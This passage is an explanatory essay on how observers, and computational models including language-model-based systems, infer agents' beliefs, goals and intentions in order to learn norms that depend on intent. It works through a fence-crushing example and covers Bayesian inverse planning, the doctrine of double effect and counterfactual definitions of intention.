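# Inferring intentions from observed behavior to learn norms that depend on intent

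## Why outcomes alone cannot teach a rule about intent

Inferring intentions from behavior means using what an agent did and what followed to work out what the agent was trying to bring about. People do this all the time, criminal courts do it in most trials, and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of it. A norm is a rule shared by a group about what may, must or must not be done. Many norms treat the same damage differently depending on whether someone meant it, expected it or had no idea it would happen. To learn such a norm by watching others, a child, a newcomer to a country or a machine has to infer what people intended or expected, because this can't be observed directly.

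### Three drivers and one fence

Suppose three truck drivers can each get home by a short lane or by a longer road that takes 2 more units of time and fuel. A neighbor's fence juts into the lane, and any truck that goes that way crushes it. The drivers make the trip on different days, with the fence rebuilt each time, and all three take the lane.

The hostile driver wants the fence down. The indifferent driver has nothing against the fence but knows it will fall and accepts that to save 2 units. The unaware driver does not know the fence is there. An observer would record the same thing for all three, that the driver took the lane and crushed the fence.

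The hostile driver caused intended harm, which is harm the agent acted to bring about. The indifferent driver caused a foreseen side effect, which is harm the agent expected but did not act to bring about. The unaware driver caused accidental harm, which is harm the agent did not expect. Here the accidental harm resulted from a false belief, but in other cases it results from a slip or a planning mistake.

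The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew this distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. Bentham kept the killing the same and varied Tyrrel's state of mind. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, it was "obliquely" intentional. It was "directly" intentional only if the prospect of killing the king was one of the reasons he shot.

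Bentham also divided direct intention in two. Tyrrel might have killed the king purely out of hatred, which makes the harm an end, or in order to rob the body, which makes it a means. Similarly, the hostile driver may hate the neighbor and want the fence wrecked, or he may want it out of the way so that his cattle can get at the neighbor's grass. Both count as intended harm, because in both cases he drives down the lane in order to bring the fence down.

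A person can want a harm and cause it without intending it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plans to kill his uncle and then runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, the unaware driver might loathe the neighbor and be delighted to hear about the fence afterwards, but the damage would still have been an accident.

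### Rules about outcomes and rules about intent

The rule "never crush a fence" is an outcome-based norm, because whether an agent has broken it depends only on observable actions and states. If the rule is instead "never crush a fence on purpose", it is an intention-sensitive norm, because the answer also depends on what the agent intended.

English law has some rules that depend on a person's state of mind and others that don't, and both can apply to a damaged fence. Under the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, a person who damages someone else's property without lawful excuse commits an offence only if they intended the damage or were reckless about it. With some exceptions, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the owner of straying livestock strictly liable for damage the animals do on a neighbor's land, regardless of the owner's state of mind.

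Intention-sensitive rules do not all draw the line in the same place, as the three drivers show.

| Driver | "Never crush a fence" | "Never crush a fence on purpose" | Criminal Damage Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | breach | breach | offence |
| Indifferent | breach | no breach | offence |
| Unaware | breach | no breach | no offence |

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has a finer scale. A person acts "purposely" if they consciously aim to cause the result, and "knowingly" if they are aware that it is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. The hostile driver acts purposely and the indifferent driver knowingly. The unaware driver's ignorance is a defense to any charge that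 requires purpose or knowledge. If a careful driver would have seen the fence, it is not a defense to a charge that requires only negligence.

Moral philosophers have focused mostly on the distinction between the hostile and the indifferent driver. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense, holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even where causing it as a means to the same good end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. One aims at the deaths to break the enemy's morale, and the other aims at a military target and foresees the deaths. The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good is large enough to offset the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less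 harmful alternatives. The indifferent driver would do badly on both counts, because a good road was available for 2 units. The rule "Never crush a fence on purpose" keeps only the part of the doctrine that concerns intention.

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence suggesting that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the intent behind it, but give intent less weight when deciding on punishment. The evidence also suggests that the weight people give to intent varies between societies.

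*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) represents a norm as a function that takes a history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A learner that uses this representation cannot express the rule about purpose. The rule requires a 1 for the hostile driver and a 0 for the unaware one, but both drivers have the same history, so any such function returns the same value for both. Observing more trips down the lane would not help, because the norm needs a second input, the agent's mental state, which the notebook does not record.

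### How a learner gets the rule wrong

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, it is usually called a reward function. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The three drivers have different utilities or different beliefs, and probably different policies, but the notebook records only one situation, in which all three happened to act the same way.

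A learner who is unsure which hypothesis is true can give each one a probability. The prior is the probability before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". In words, a hypothesis becomes more probable to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than the other hypotheses did.

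Suppose the true rule in a village is "never crush a fence on purpose". The villagers always scold hostile drivers and never scold unaware ones. (This example leaves out indifferent drivers for now.) A newcomer sees only the crushed fences and the scoldings, and considers two hypotheses, initially giving each a 50% probability. Under the first, the village bans all fence-crushing, and neighbors scold nine crushings out of ten. Under the second, there is no ban, but bad-tempered neighbors still scold one in ten.

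After one scolding, the posterior probability of a ban is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. If the driver is let off instead, it is 10%. Every scolding multiplies the odds in favor of a ban by 9, and every let-off divides them by 9. If unaware drivers crush eight fences and are let off, while hostile drivers crush two and are scolded, the odds are 531,441 to 1 against a ban, and the newcomer concludes that crushing fences is allowed. The next village has the same rule, but the owners have painted their fences orange and accidents are rare. If hostile drivers crush eight fences there and unaware drivers crush two, the odds are 531,441 to 1 in favor of a ban on all crushing, and the newcomer will condemn the two drivers who made an honest mistake.

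The newcomer is almost certain in both villages, and wrong both times. The villages differed in their mix of drivers. A more flexible learner could add a third hypothesis, that crushing is banned but neighbors enforce the ban only one time in five. This would fit the first village well but fail in the second, where neighbors scold four crushings in five.

### Two inferences that depend on each other

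To learn the rule correctly, a learner must infer both the mental state behind an act and the rule that refers to that mental state, and each inference depends on the other. The learner can't classify a crushed fence as a breach or a harmless case without deciding what the driver intended. But the driver's intention is hard to judge without knowing the local norms, because norms also influence what people do. A driver who takes the road may care about the fence, or may only be obeying a rule about it.

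*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the trolley problem to show that the same action can suggest different intentions. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on the main track unless someone throws a switch to send it down a side track. If one stranger is on the main track and two are on the side track, throwing the switch looks like an intention to kill the two. If the person on the main track is the agent's brother, the same action looks like loyalty. The agent is following a norm of valuing loved ones more and does not intend the two deaths.

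Then put the brother on the side track and two strangers on the main one. An agent who throws the switch may be following a norm that all lives count equally. Or the agent may have wanted the brother dead. Neither the norm nor the intention can be settled alone, so the model computes them together:

P(intention, desires, norm | action) ∝ P(desires, norm) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(action | intention)

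The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The three factors after it represent the observer's steps in order. The observer starts with a prior over the agent's desires and the norm the agent follows, works out what an agent with those desires and that norm would intend, and checks whether that intention would have produced the action.

This is only part of learning a rule about intent. The model infers which of two norms the agent holds about whose life counts for more, but the researchers built in the assumption that intending harm makes an act less permissible, which a learner in the village has to discover.

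### What a learner may have to go on

The evidence comes in several kinds, and they are not equally good at revealing a rule about intent.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a diner, Bailey, who leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it. Participants then thought it less likely that the restaurant had a norm of returning trays. A parallel story about littering gave the same pattern. The model that best matched people's judgments across the two stories, with an average correlation of 0.94, treated norms as shaping both what people want and what they do. Versions with norms but no desires did far worse, with correlations of 0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter. So people seem to separate what someone wanted from what the rules required. But the models don't represent what Bailey believed, so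 a diner who never noticed the return station would count as evidence against the norm just as much as one who saw it and walked out.

More detail about the drivers' behavior can help. If the notebook also recorded that one driver braked hard at the last second and another sped up, the three entries would no longer be the same.

Praise and punishment also show a learner how other people judge an act. In the tray story, when a bystander, Casey, asked Bailey to take the tray back, belief in the norm rose again. Such reactions are valuable for learning a norm that depends on intent, because the scolder may know things about the person being scolded that the learner does not. But the scolder also has a motive, and it affects what the learner can conclude. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) invented societies with unfamiliar acts such as "daxing" and asked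 358 people what they concluded when an authority punished someone for one. If participants had read that the authority cared about justice, punishment made the act seem considerably more wrong. If they had read that the authority did not much care about justice, punishment had much less effect on how wrong the act seemed. When they already believed the act was harmless, punishment mostly lowered their opinion of the authority, whom they now saw as biased.

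The newcomer in the village could also misread the neighbors' reactions. When the neighbors scold the hostile driver and excuse the unaware one, the rule may depend on intent, or they may just like the second driver better. Praise is probably a weaker guide than blame because, as Kupfer and colleagues report, it typically depends less on whether the person meant to do good.

Permissibility judgments are people's answers when asked whether an action was all right. Researchers can collect them while changing one feature of a case at a time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people for yes-or-no verdicts on eleven arrangements of the trolley tracks. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken et al., 2024) reports ratings of both permissibility and intention for the same stories. People rated a harm as less permissible and more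 intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect. But whether the harm would have happened anyway had a larger effect on both ratings, so a drop in permissibility may not reflect a rule about intent.

Asking people what an agent intended also risks circularity. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many would say that this person intended the death, but that someone who diverts the same trolley onto the workman to save five people did not. A learner that treats such answers as neutral reports of the agent's mental state, and uses them to learn the moral rule, is partly assuming the rule it is trying to learn.

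Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of intent. "I didn't see the fence" distinguishes the unaware driver from the other two. Some communities routinely collect such reasons. Among Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, according to Kupfer and colleagues, people openly discuss an accused deserter's motives, such as cowardice, before they impose any punishment. But wherever a norm excuses accidents, the hostile driver has an incentive to say he didn't see the fence either. Bentham noted that an honest defendant faces the same difficulty, since a man who aims a blow at your cheek and puts out your eye will have trouble proving that he wasn't aiming at the eye.

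## Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

A driver loses nothing by lying about the fence, but taking a longer route uses more of his time and fuel. His choice of route is therefore useful evidence about what he wants and believes, whatever he says afterwards. Inverse planning uses this evidence to infer an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which of them would have made a planner act as the agent did. A model that uses Bayes' rule to do this for beliefs as well as goals is called a Bayesian theory of mind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states to others.

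### How inverse planning works

An ordinary planner, such as a satnav, works out a route from a destination and a map. Inverse planning works back in three steps from the route to the destination and the map.

First, the observer lists hypotheses about what the driver believes and wants. Each hypothesis pairs a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, with a utility function u. For example, one hypothesis might be that the driver thinks the lane is clear and strongly wants to avoid damaging a fence.

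Second, a planner turns each hypothesis into a prediction. For every available action a, it calculates the expected utility, which is the average utility over the possible states of the world s, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is:

EU(a) = Σ b(s) × u(a, s)

Σ means "add up over all the states s". The formula uses the agent's beliefs rather than the facts, so a fence the driver doesn't know about doesn't affect his expected utility, however much he would mind breaking it.

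A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected utility. Real people don't, and a model that assumed they did would break down the first time someone took a slightly worse route. Most models therefore assume noisy-rational choice, also known as softmax or Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(a | b, u) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

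The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he almost always takes the best option. With only two routes, the formula simplifies to

P(lane) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage))

where the advantage is the expected utility of the lane minus that of the road.

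Third, Bayes' rule turns the predictions around:

P(b, u | a) ∝ P(a | b, u) × P(b, u)

If the observer sees several actions, the observer multiplies their probabilities, taking into account that the agent's beliefs change as the agent sees new things. In a journey of many steps, the value of each step also includes how well the agent can expect to do afterwards, so a step toward a dead end has a low value.

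### The fence in numbers

Suppose β = 1 and the lane saves 2 units. The hostile driver also values breaking the fence at 2 units, so his advantage from the lane is 4. The indifferent driver has a slight preference, worth 1 unit, for leaving the fence standing, so his advantage is 1. The unaware driver would count breaking the fence as a loss of 5 units, but he doesn't know it is there, so his advantage is 2. Suppose also that the observer initially thinks 5% of drivers are hostile, 35% are indifferent and 60% are unaware.

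On a second trip, roadworks have made the lane 2 units longer than the other route, and someone has cut back the hedge, so the fence is in plain view. The hostile driver's advantage from the lane drops to 0, because the extra 2 units cancel out his pleasure in the damage. The indifferent driver's advantage is now −3. The driver who was unaware the first time now sees the fence, and his advantage is −7.

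| Driver | Prior | P(lane), trip 1 | Posterior after trip 1 | P(lane), trip 2 | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Indifferent | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Unaware at first | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

After the first trip, the posterior is almost the same as the prior, because all three drivers were likely to take the lane. An observer who started with a 50% probability that the driver was hostile, and split the rest evenly between the other two possibilities, would end up at 55%.

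The second trip is far more informative, because the lane is now a bad choice for anyone who doesn't want the fence broken. A hostile driver is about 550 times as likely to take the lane as a driver who has just noticed the fence and would hate to break it. If the driver takes the road instead, the probability that he is hostile falls from 6% to 3%.

The result depends on β. In the model, only noise can make an indifferent driver take the lane on the second trip, because doing so leaves him 3 units worse off. The posterior probability of hostility is 99.8% if drivers are more reliable (β = 3 on both trips), but only 11% if they are erratic (β = 0.2).

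It also depends on the list of hypotheses. The table has no row for a driver who didn't know about the fence on the first trip but would have been glad to break it. Suppose such drivers account for 5 of the 60 percentage points assigned to unaware drivers. After both trips, there is a 79% chance that the driver wants the fence down, but only a 42% chance that he wanted this and also knew about the fence the first time. The second trip is mostly evidence about how he feels about the fence, so the first crushing could still have been an accident.

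### Goals in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. Participants watched a dot, representing an intelligent alien, move across a grid toward one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of an inverse planner that assumed every step took the alien effort.

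When the wall was solid, an alien walking around it could equally well have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants who saw an alien walk around the wall thought B was less likely to be its goal. The alien made the same movements in both cases, but when there was a gap, it had passed up a better route to B. The second trip past the fence is informative for the same reason, since the driver has passed up an easier road.

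Sixteen people judged 99 of these animations. The best model allowed the alien to change its goal now and then, and its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82. But a crude rule that used only the alien's latest move reached 0.96, because in most animations the alien was heading for its goal. The rule failed when the latest moves were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. After an alien had walked around a wall with a gap in it, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule made them about equally likely.

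Two further experiments separated the models more clearly. In one, 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The changing-goal model reached 0.95, the latest-move rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model only 0.57. In the other, 23 people watched aliens take various routes to a goal and then predicted the route from a new starting point. A model that allowed for subgoals, or places the alien wanted to visit on the way, reached 0.96, while the fixed-goal model scored −0.03, no better than guessing. People were more confident that there was a subgoal when the detour was long and when the alien passed through the same spot from several starting points. Similarly, a driver who goes by way of the fence wherever he sets out from probably has a reason to go there.

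The best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5 across the three experiments, so a learner can't assume that the best value in one setting holds in another.

These models also assume that the agent knows everything about the maze. An observer who assumed the same about the drivers would misjudge the one who didn't know about the fence. If he had known about it and counted its loss as 5 units, the lane would have been 3 units worse for him than the road, and he would have taken it only about 5% of the time. Seeing him take the lane, the observer would probably conclude that he didn't care about the fence.

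### Beliefs and desires together

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking spot from his view. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought a Mexican truck would be there. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so no rule about what he walked toward could identify it as his goal.

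The model treats this as one inference about several unknowns. For a single action, it is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The rightmost factor is the observer's prior over what the student believes, what he wants and where the trucks are. The next factor to the left describes what he can see from where he stands, and the one after that describes how seeing it changes his belief. The leftmost factor is the noisy-rational planner, which gives the probability of his next step.

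Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts were. The researchers also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, another assumed that walking took no effort, and the third used only cues from his movements. The correlations with people's judgments were as follows:

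| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the student has no false beliefs can't predict people's judgments about what the student believes. It also predicts their judgments about desires less well, because it has to explain every odd movement by what the student wants. Including the effort of walking is just as important, because if walking took no effort, going around the building would show nothing about how much the student hoped to find there. Movement cues predict belief judgments as well as the full model does, which somewhat weakens the case for the full model. But the researchers had to fit the cues separately to each kind of judgment, and the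 cues predicted the other judgments poorly.

The factor for what the agent can see is especially useful in the drivers' case. The model gives a high probability to ignorance if a hedge hides the fence from the road, but not if the fence is in plain view. However, the model assumes that the agent registers everything in his line of sight, so it can't represent the kind of driver a negligence rule is meant for, one who looked straight at the fence and failed to notice it.

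These experiments compared the models' inferences with people's judgments. The dots on the screen had no real beliefs or goals, so a high correlation shows only that a model's inferences resemble people's, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are.

A neighbor who finds the fence flat in the morning sees only the result of the driver's actions. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) extends inverse planning to cases like this, where the observer has a single snapshot. Its algorithm imagines paths that could have led the agent to the observed state and from there to each possible goal. A path counts for more if a noisy-rational agent would probably have taken it. Shorter paths also count for more, because a snapshot taken at a random moment is more likely to catch any given point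 on a short path than on a long one. In a small grid, an earlier method needed over 300,000 imagined paths per goal. The new algorithm got comparable results with 10 by working backward from the snapshot as well as forward. But inference from a snapshot depends more on the prior, because the neighbor has to guess the driver's route as well as his motives.

### False beliefs, slips and planning mistakes

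Accidental harm can come from a false belief, a slip or a planning mistake, and each requires a different addition to the model.

A driver with a false belief about the world still does what he means to do. The food-truck model handles this case by keeping what the agent believes separate from what is true.

A driver who slips has the right belief and a good plan but carries the plan out badly. For example, he means to stay on the road, but his foot catches the accelerator. Noisy-rational choice allows for some slips, but it oddly makes an error less likely the worse its consequences. This is reasonable for careless choices, which people tend to avoid when a lot is at stake, but a driver's foot is no less likely to slip off a pedal when there is a fence nearby.

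A driver who makes a planning mistake knows all the relevant facts but doesn't think them through. He knows about the fence and the width of his truck, but turns into the lane without considering what will follow from them. Halfway down, he finds that he can't turn around. A standard planner always works out the consequences, so an observer who models him with one will assume that he foresaw the damage.

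Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modeled this kind of mistake with a planner that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020. The planner looks a limited, randomly varying number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The probability that it explores a state s next is proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A higher γ makes the search more random.

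The 2021 model adds slips as a separate step. With a small probability (5% in the best-fitting versions), the agent does something other than what it planned. The agent can also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer" instead. Such an agent might form too many plans to list, so the algorithm keeps a few hundred guesses about its goal and plan, extends them as new actions come in, and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted those actions.

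In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent try to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it would need, and got stuck at the second door. People realized that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The bounded model made the same inference. At that moment, the standard noisy-rational model assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, which the agent could still reach.

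The bounded model had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments over all 16 animations, and 0.86 in a second experiment, in which 27 people watched an agent spell words with blocks. Both correlations were higher than the simpler models', but the advantage came mainly from particular kinds of mistakes. When the agent only slipped, simpler models did slightly better. The standard model also did well on short-sighted planning in the block task, probably because mistakes the agent undid within a move or two look much like slips.

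Identifying the kind of mistake someone made is harder than inferring their goal. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% noticed one in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. They could infer the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. But a learner has to distinguish slips from poor planning to find out whether a norm excuses one and not the other.

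The timing of the agent's correction can help show whether the mistake was a slip, a false belief or poor planning. Someone who steps out of the house and immediately turns back for their keys has probably just slipped, but someone who turns back at the bus stop probably failed to plan. We would expect a driver who slips to brake at once, and a driver with a false belief to brake when the fence comes into view. A poor planner might carry on until he finds he has run out of room. Timing doesn't help if the fence falls before the driver can react.

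### Using language models to build the models

Researchers built all of these models by hand, each for one small world. Someone had to decide in advance that the parking spots and lines of sight mattered, and write down every belief the student might have. This wouldn't be practical for a learner watching ordinary life in a village. Two systems from 2025 use language models to do much of this work.

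*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model at almost every step. The language model selects the relevant mental states in a story, proposes a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model included only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believed, and it gave a 50% probability that she did. The system then added her goal and her action, which help because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly use damaged roses.

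AutoToM decides whether to expand a model by giving it a score:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is, and α sets the penalty for complexity. If the score is too low, the system adds another mental variable or looks further back in the story. On five sets of test questions about mental states, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct. GPT-4o, the language model it ran on, averaged 63.4% when answering the questions directly. Models whose structure the researchers specified by hand reached 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy only slightly.

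AutoToM still sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, gives inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a mental state that matters. Its scoring rule is also a poor fit for the fence example. After the first trip, the entropy of the correct posterior is 0.82, above AutoToM's threshold of 0.693. The system would keep searching for a more confident answer, although the evidence doesn't support one. If it found none, it would report the most probable hypothesis, that the driver was unaware. Reporting only that hypothesis works well on test questions with one right answer, but a learner trying to work out a norm would be better off keeping the 37% chance that he knew.

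*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The paper's system, LIRAS, uses one to turn a written description and a series of pictures into a formal model of the world and the agent. An ordinary inverse planner then infers the agent's beliefs and desires. On the food-truck scenarios, LIRAS's answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.80 for belief and 0.75 for desire. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered the same questions directly, reached 0.52 and 0.45.

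This result depended on the planner. When the researchers kept the formal model but had the language model do the inference itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. LIRAS used a small language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a stronger one might have done better.

In a task about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, o3 was slightly better than LIRAS at judging how hard each terrain was to cross. It was also slightly better on two of the five versions of the gem task. But o3 did worse than LIRAS when the instructions changed a rule so that each key could open several doors, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.75 for LIRAS. The comparisons for both systems used language models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the gaps may be smaller now.

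LIRAS works only in grid worlds, and it needs a full list of possible actions and explicit rules, such as that people can't walk through buildings. The language model sometimes makes things up or writes code that doesn't run, so the system has to check its output and try again. For the fence, a bigger worry is that the language model could write a model that runs but omits the possibility that the driver was unaware, in which case the planner would never find it. But because the hypotheses are written down, a person can at least check for the omission.

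### Why beliefs and goals are not yet intentions

Suppose an observer knew everything these models try to infer. The driver knew about the fence on the first trip, and he valued its fall at 2 units. The lane also saved him 2 units, so he would have had a good reason to take it even without the fence. He may have driven down the lane to break the fence, or he may have been on his way home and considered the damage a bonus. The planner adds the two benefits and predicts the same choice in both cases.

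On the second trip, he can't have taken the lane to save time, because it takes longer. If he chose it deliberately, only the fence could have made it worthwhile. But the figure of 2 units doesn't show whether he wanted the damage for its own sake or so that his cattle could get at the grass.

The food-truck model has a similar gap. One could say that the student walked around the building to get to the Mexican truck, or that he went to see which truck was there and meant to eat at it if it was the Mexican one. Baker and colleagues note that people distinguish these two kinds of goals but that their model doesn't represent the difference explicitly. The maze models don't represent side effects at all, so if the alien had trampled a flowerbed on its way to A, they could not have represented the damage.

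To infer an agent's intention from its beliefs and utilities, the observer also needs a definition of intention that identifies which expected results the agent acted to bring about.

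## Separating intended harm from foreseen side effects

Most formal definitions of intention start from a counterfactual test, which asks whether the agent would have acted differently if the act made no difference to the outcome. If the fence had been safe either way, the indifferent driver would still have taken the lane because he only wanted to save 2 units, so the damage was a side effect. A driver who would have switched to the road must have intended to damage the fence. The test gives wrong answers in some simple cases, and researchers have repaired it in stages.

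### Removing parts of the decision

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply the test to an influence diagram, a causal graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, and arrows from causes to effects. In the trolley problem, the agent's decision about the switch determines which track the trolley takes, the track determines whom the trolley hits, and being hit causes death. Each death or survival feeds into a utility node, which represents how much that outcome matters to the agent.

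Getting from the diagram to an intention takes three steps. The first is to solve the diagram by finding the optimal policy σ* (sigma star), which has the highest expected utility:

σ* = the policy σ that maximizes Σ P(ζ | σ) × U(ζ)

Here ζ (zeta) is a complete outcome, with a value for every node, and U(ζ) is its total utility. The agent has a default, such as leaving the switch alone, and departing from it carries a small penalty, so the agent never acts without a reason.

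The second step is to find the best foreseen outcome, F:

F = the outcome ζ that maximizes U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*)

F contains everything the agent optimistically expects to follow from the policy, good and bad. It covers a single outcome because efficient planners often plan for likely events and replan if something else happens.

The third step separates what the agent intends from the rest of F. The intention is a minimal set of nodes, with their values in F, whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. "Minimal" means that removing only some of those nodes would not change the policy. Everything else in F is a foreseen side effect.

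A trolley is heading for five people, and throwing a switch sends it onto a side track toward one. If each life is worth 1 unit, throwing the switch gains 5 and loses 1. If we remove the nodes for hitting and killing the one person, along with the lost unit, the agent would still throw the switch, so the death is a side effect. If we instead remove the nodes for the five, the agent would have no reason to act, so saving them is intended.

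The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the loop track in 1985. The side track curves back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if it did not hit the person on the loop and stop. Removing the node for that person's death would not change the agent's decision to throw the switch, because the trolley would still hit the person and stop. But throwing the switch would be pointless without the node for the hit, since nothing would stop the trolley. So the agent intends to hit the person but does not intend to kill them.

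The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the agent does not intend even the hit. She distinguishes doing something in order to produce an effect from doing it because it will have that effect. In her example, someone gives a party in order to have fun, but only because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up. The host would cancel if the guests weren't going to feel indebted, but does not give the party in order to make them feel that way. Kamm therefore rejects the counterfactual test, as Liao (2008) explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. Pruss (2022) describes how she applies this distinction to the loop case. The agent turns the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front. This creates a new danger from behind, which the person on the loop happens to remove by being hit. The agent relies on that hit but does not turn the trolley in order to cause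 it.

Liao replies that the distinction, even if sound, does not seem to apply to the loop, and doubts that it matters morally. An influence diagram can't represent the distinction, because the guests' sense of debt and the fun are both nodes on which the policy depends, so both count as intended.

The definition of F has problems too. Suppose the indifferent driver thinks there is a 40% chance that his truck will catch the fence. Taking the lane is worth 2 units to him if the fence survives and 1 if it doesn't. The first outcome scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the second 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so in F the fence is still standing. If it falls, the damage counts as unforeseen, although he knew the risk and took it. The *Model Penal Code*'s category of recklessness covers drivers like this, and a learner that kept only F could not represent them. When every outcome is bad, the formula also gives unlikely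 outcomes higher scores. An outcome worth −1 scores −0.9 if its probability is 0.9 but −0.1 if its probability is 0.1.

### Sampling intentions, desires and norms

So far, the observer has known the agent's utilities. When the observer has to infer them too, the model uses the joint posterior over intentions, desires and norms introduced in the example of the brother on the tracks. That formula gives only relative probabilities, which have to be divided by the overall probability of the observed action to get actual ones. The researchers could not calculate that overall probability directly, so they estimated the posterior by rejection sampling. The computer draws an agent's desires and norm at random from the prior, then solves that agent's influence diagram to find what the agent would do and intend. It keeps the agent only if the action matches the one observed. After many rounds, the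 proportion of the remaining agents with a given intention is an estimate of that intention's posterior probability.

In the trolley version, one invented agent in ten wants as many people dead as possible. Each of the others has a 5% chance, separately for each track, of wanting the people on it dead. With probability 0.55, an agent follows the norm of valuing loved ones more, and then counts a brother as equal to 30 strangers. Random noise multiplies each valuation, and each agent does whatever is best according to its own noisy values. Softmax choice instead keeps the values fixed and makes the choice noisy.

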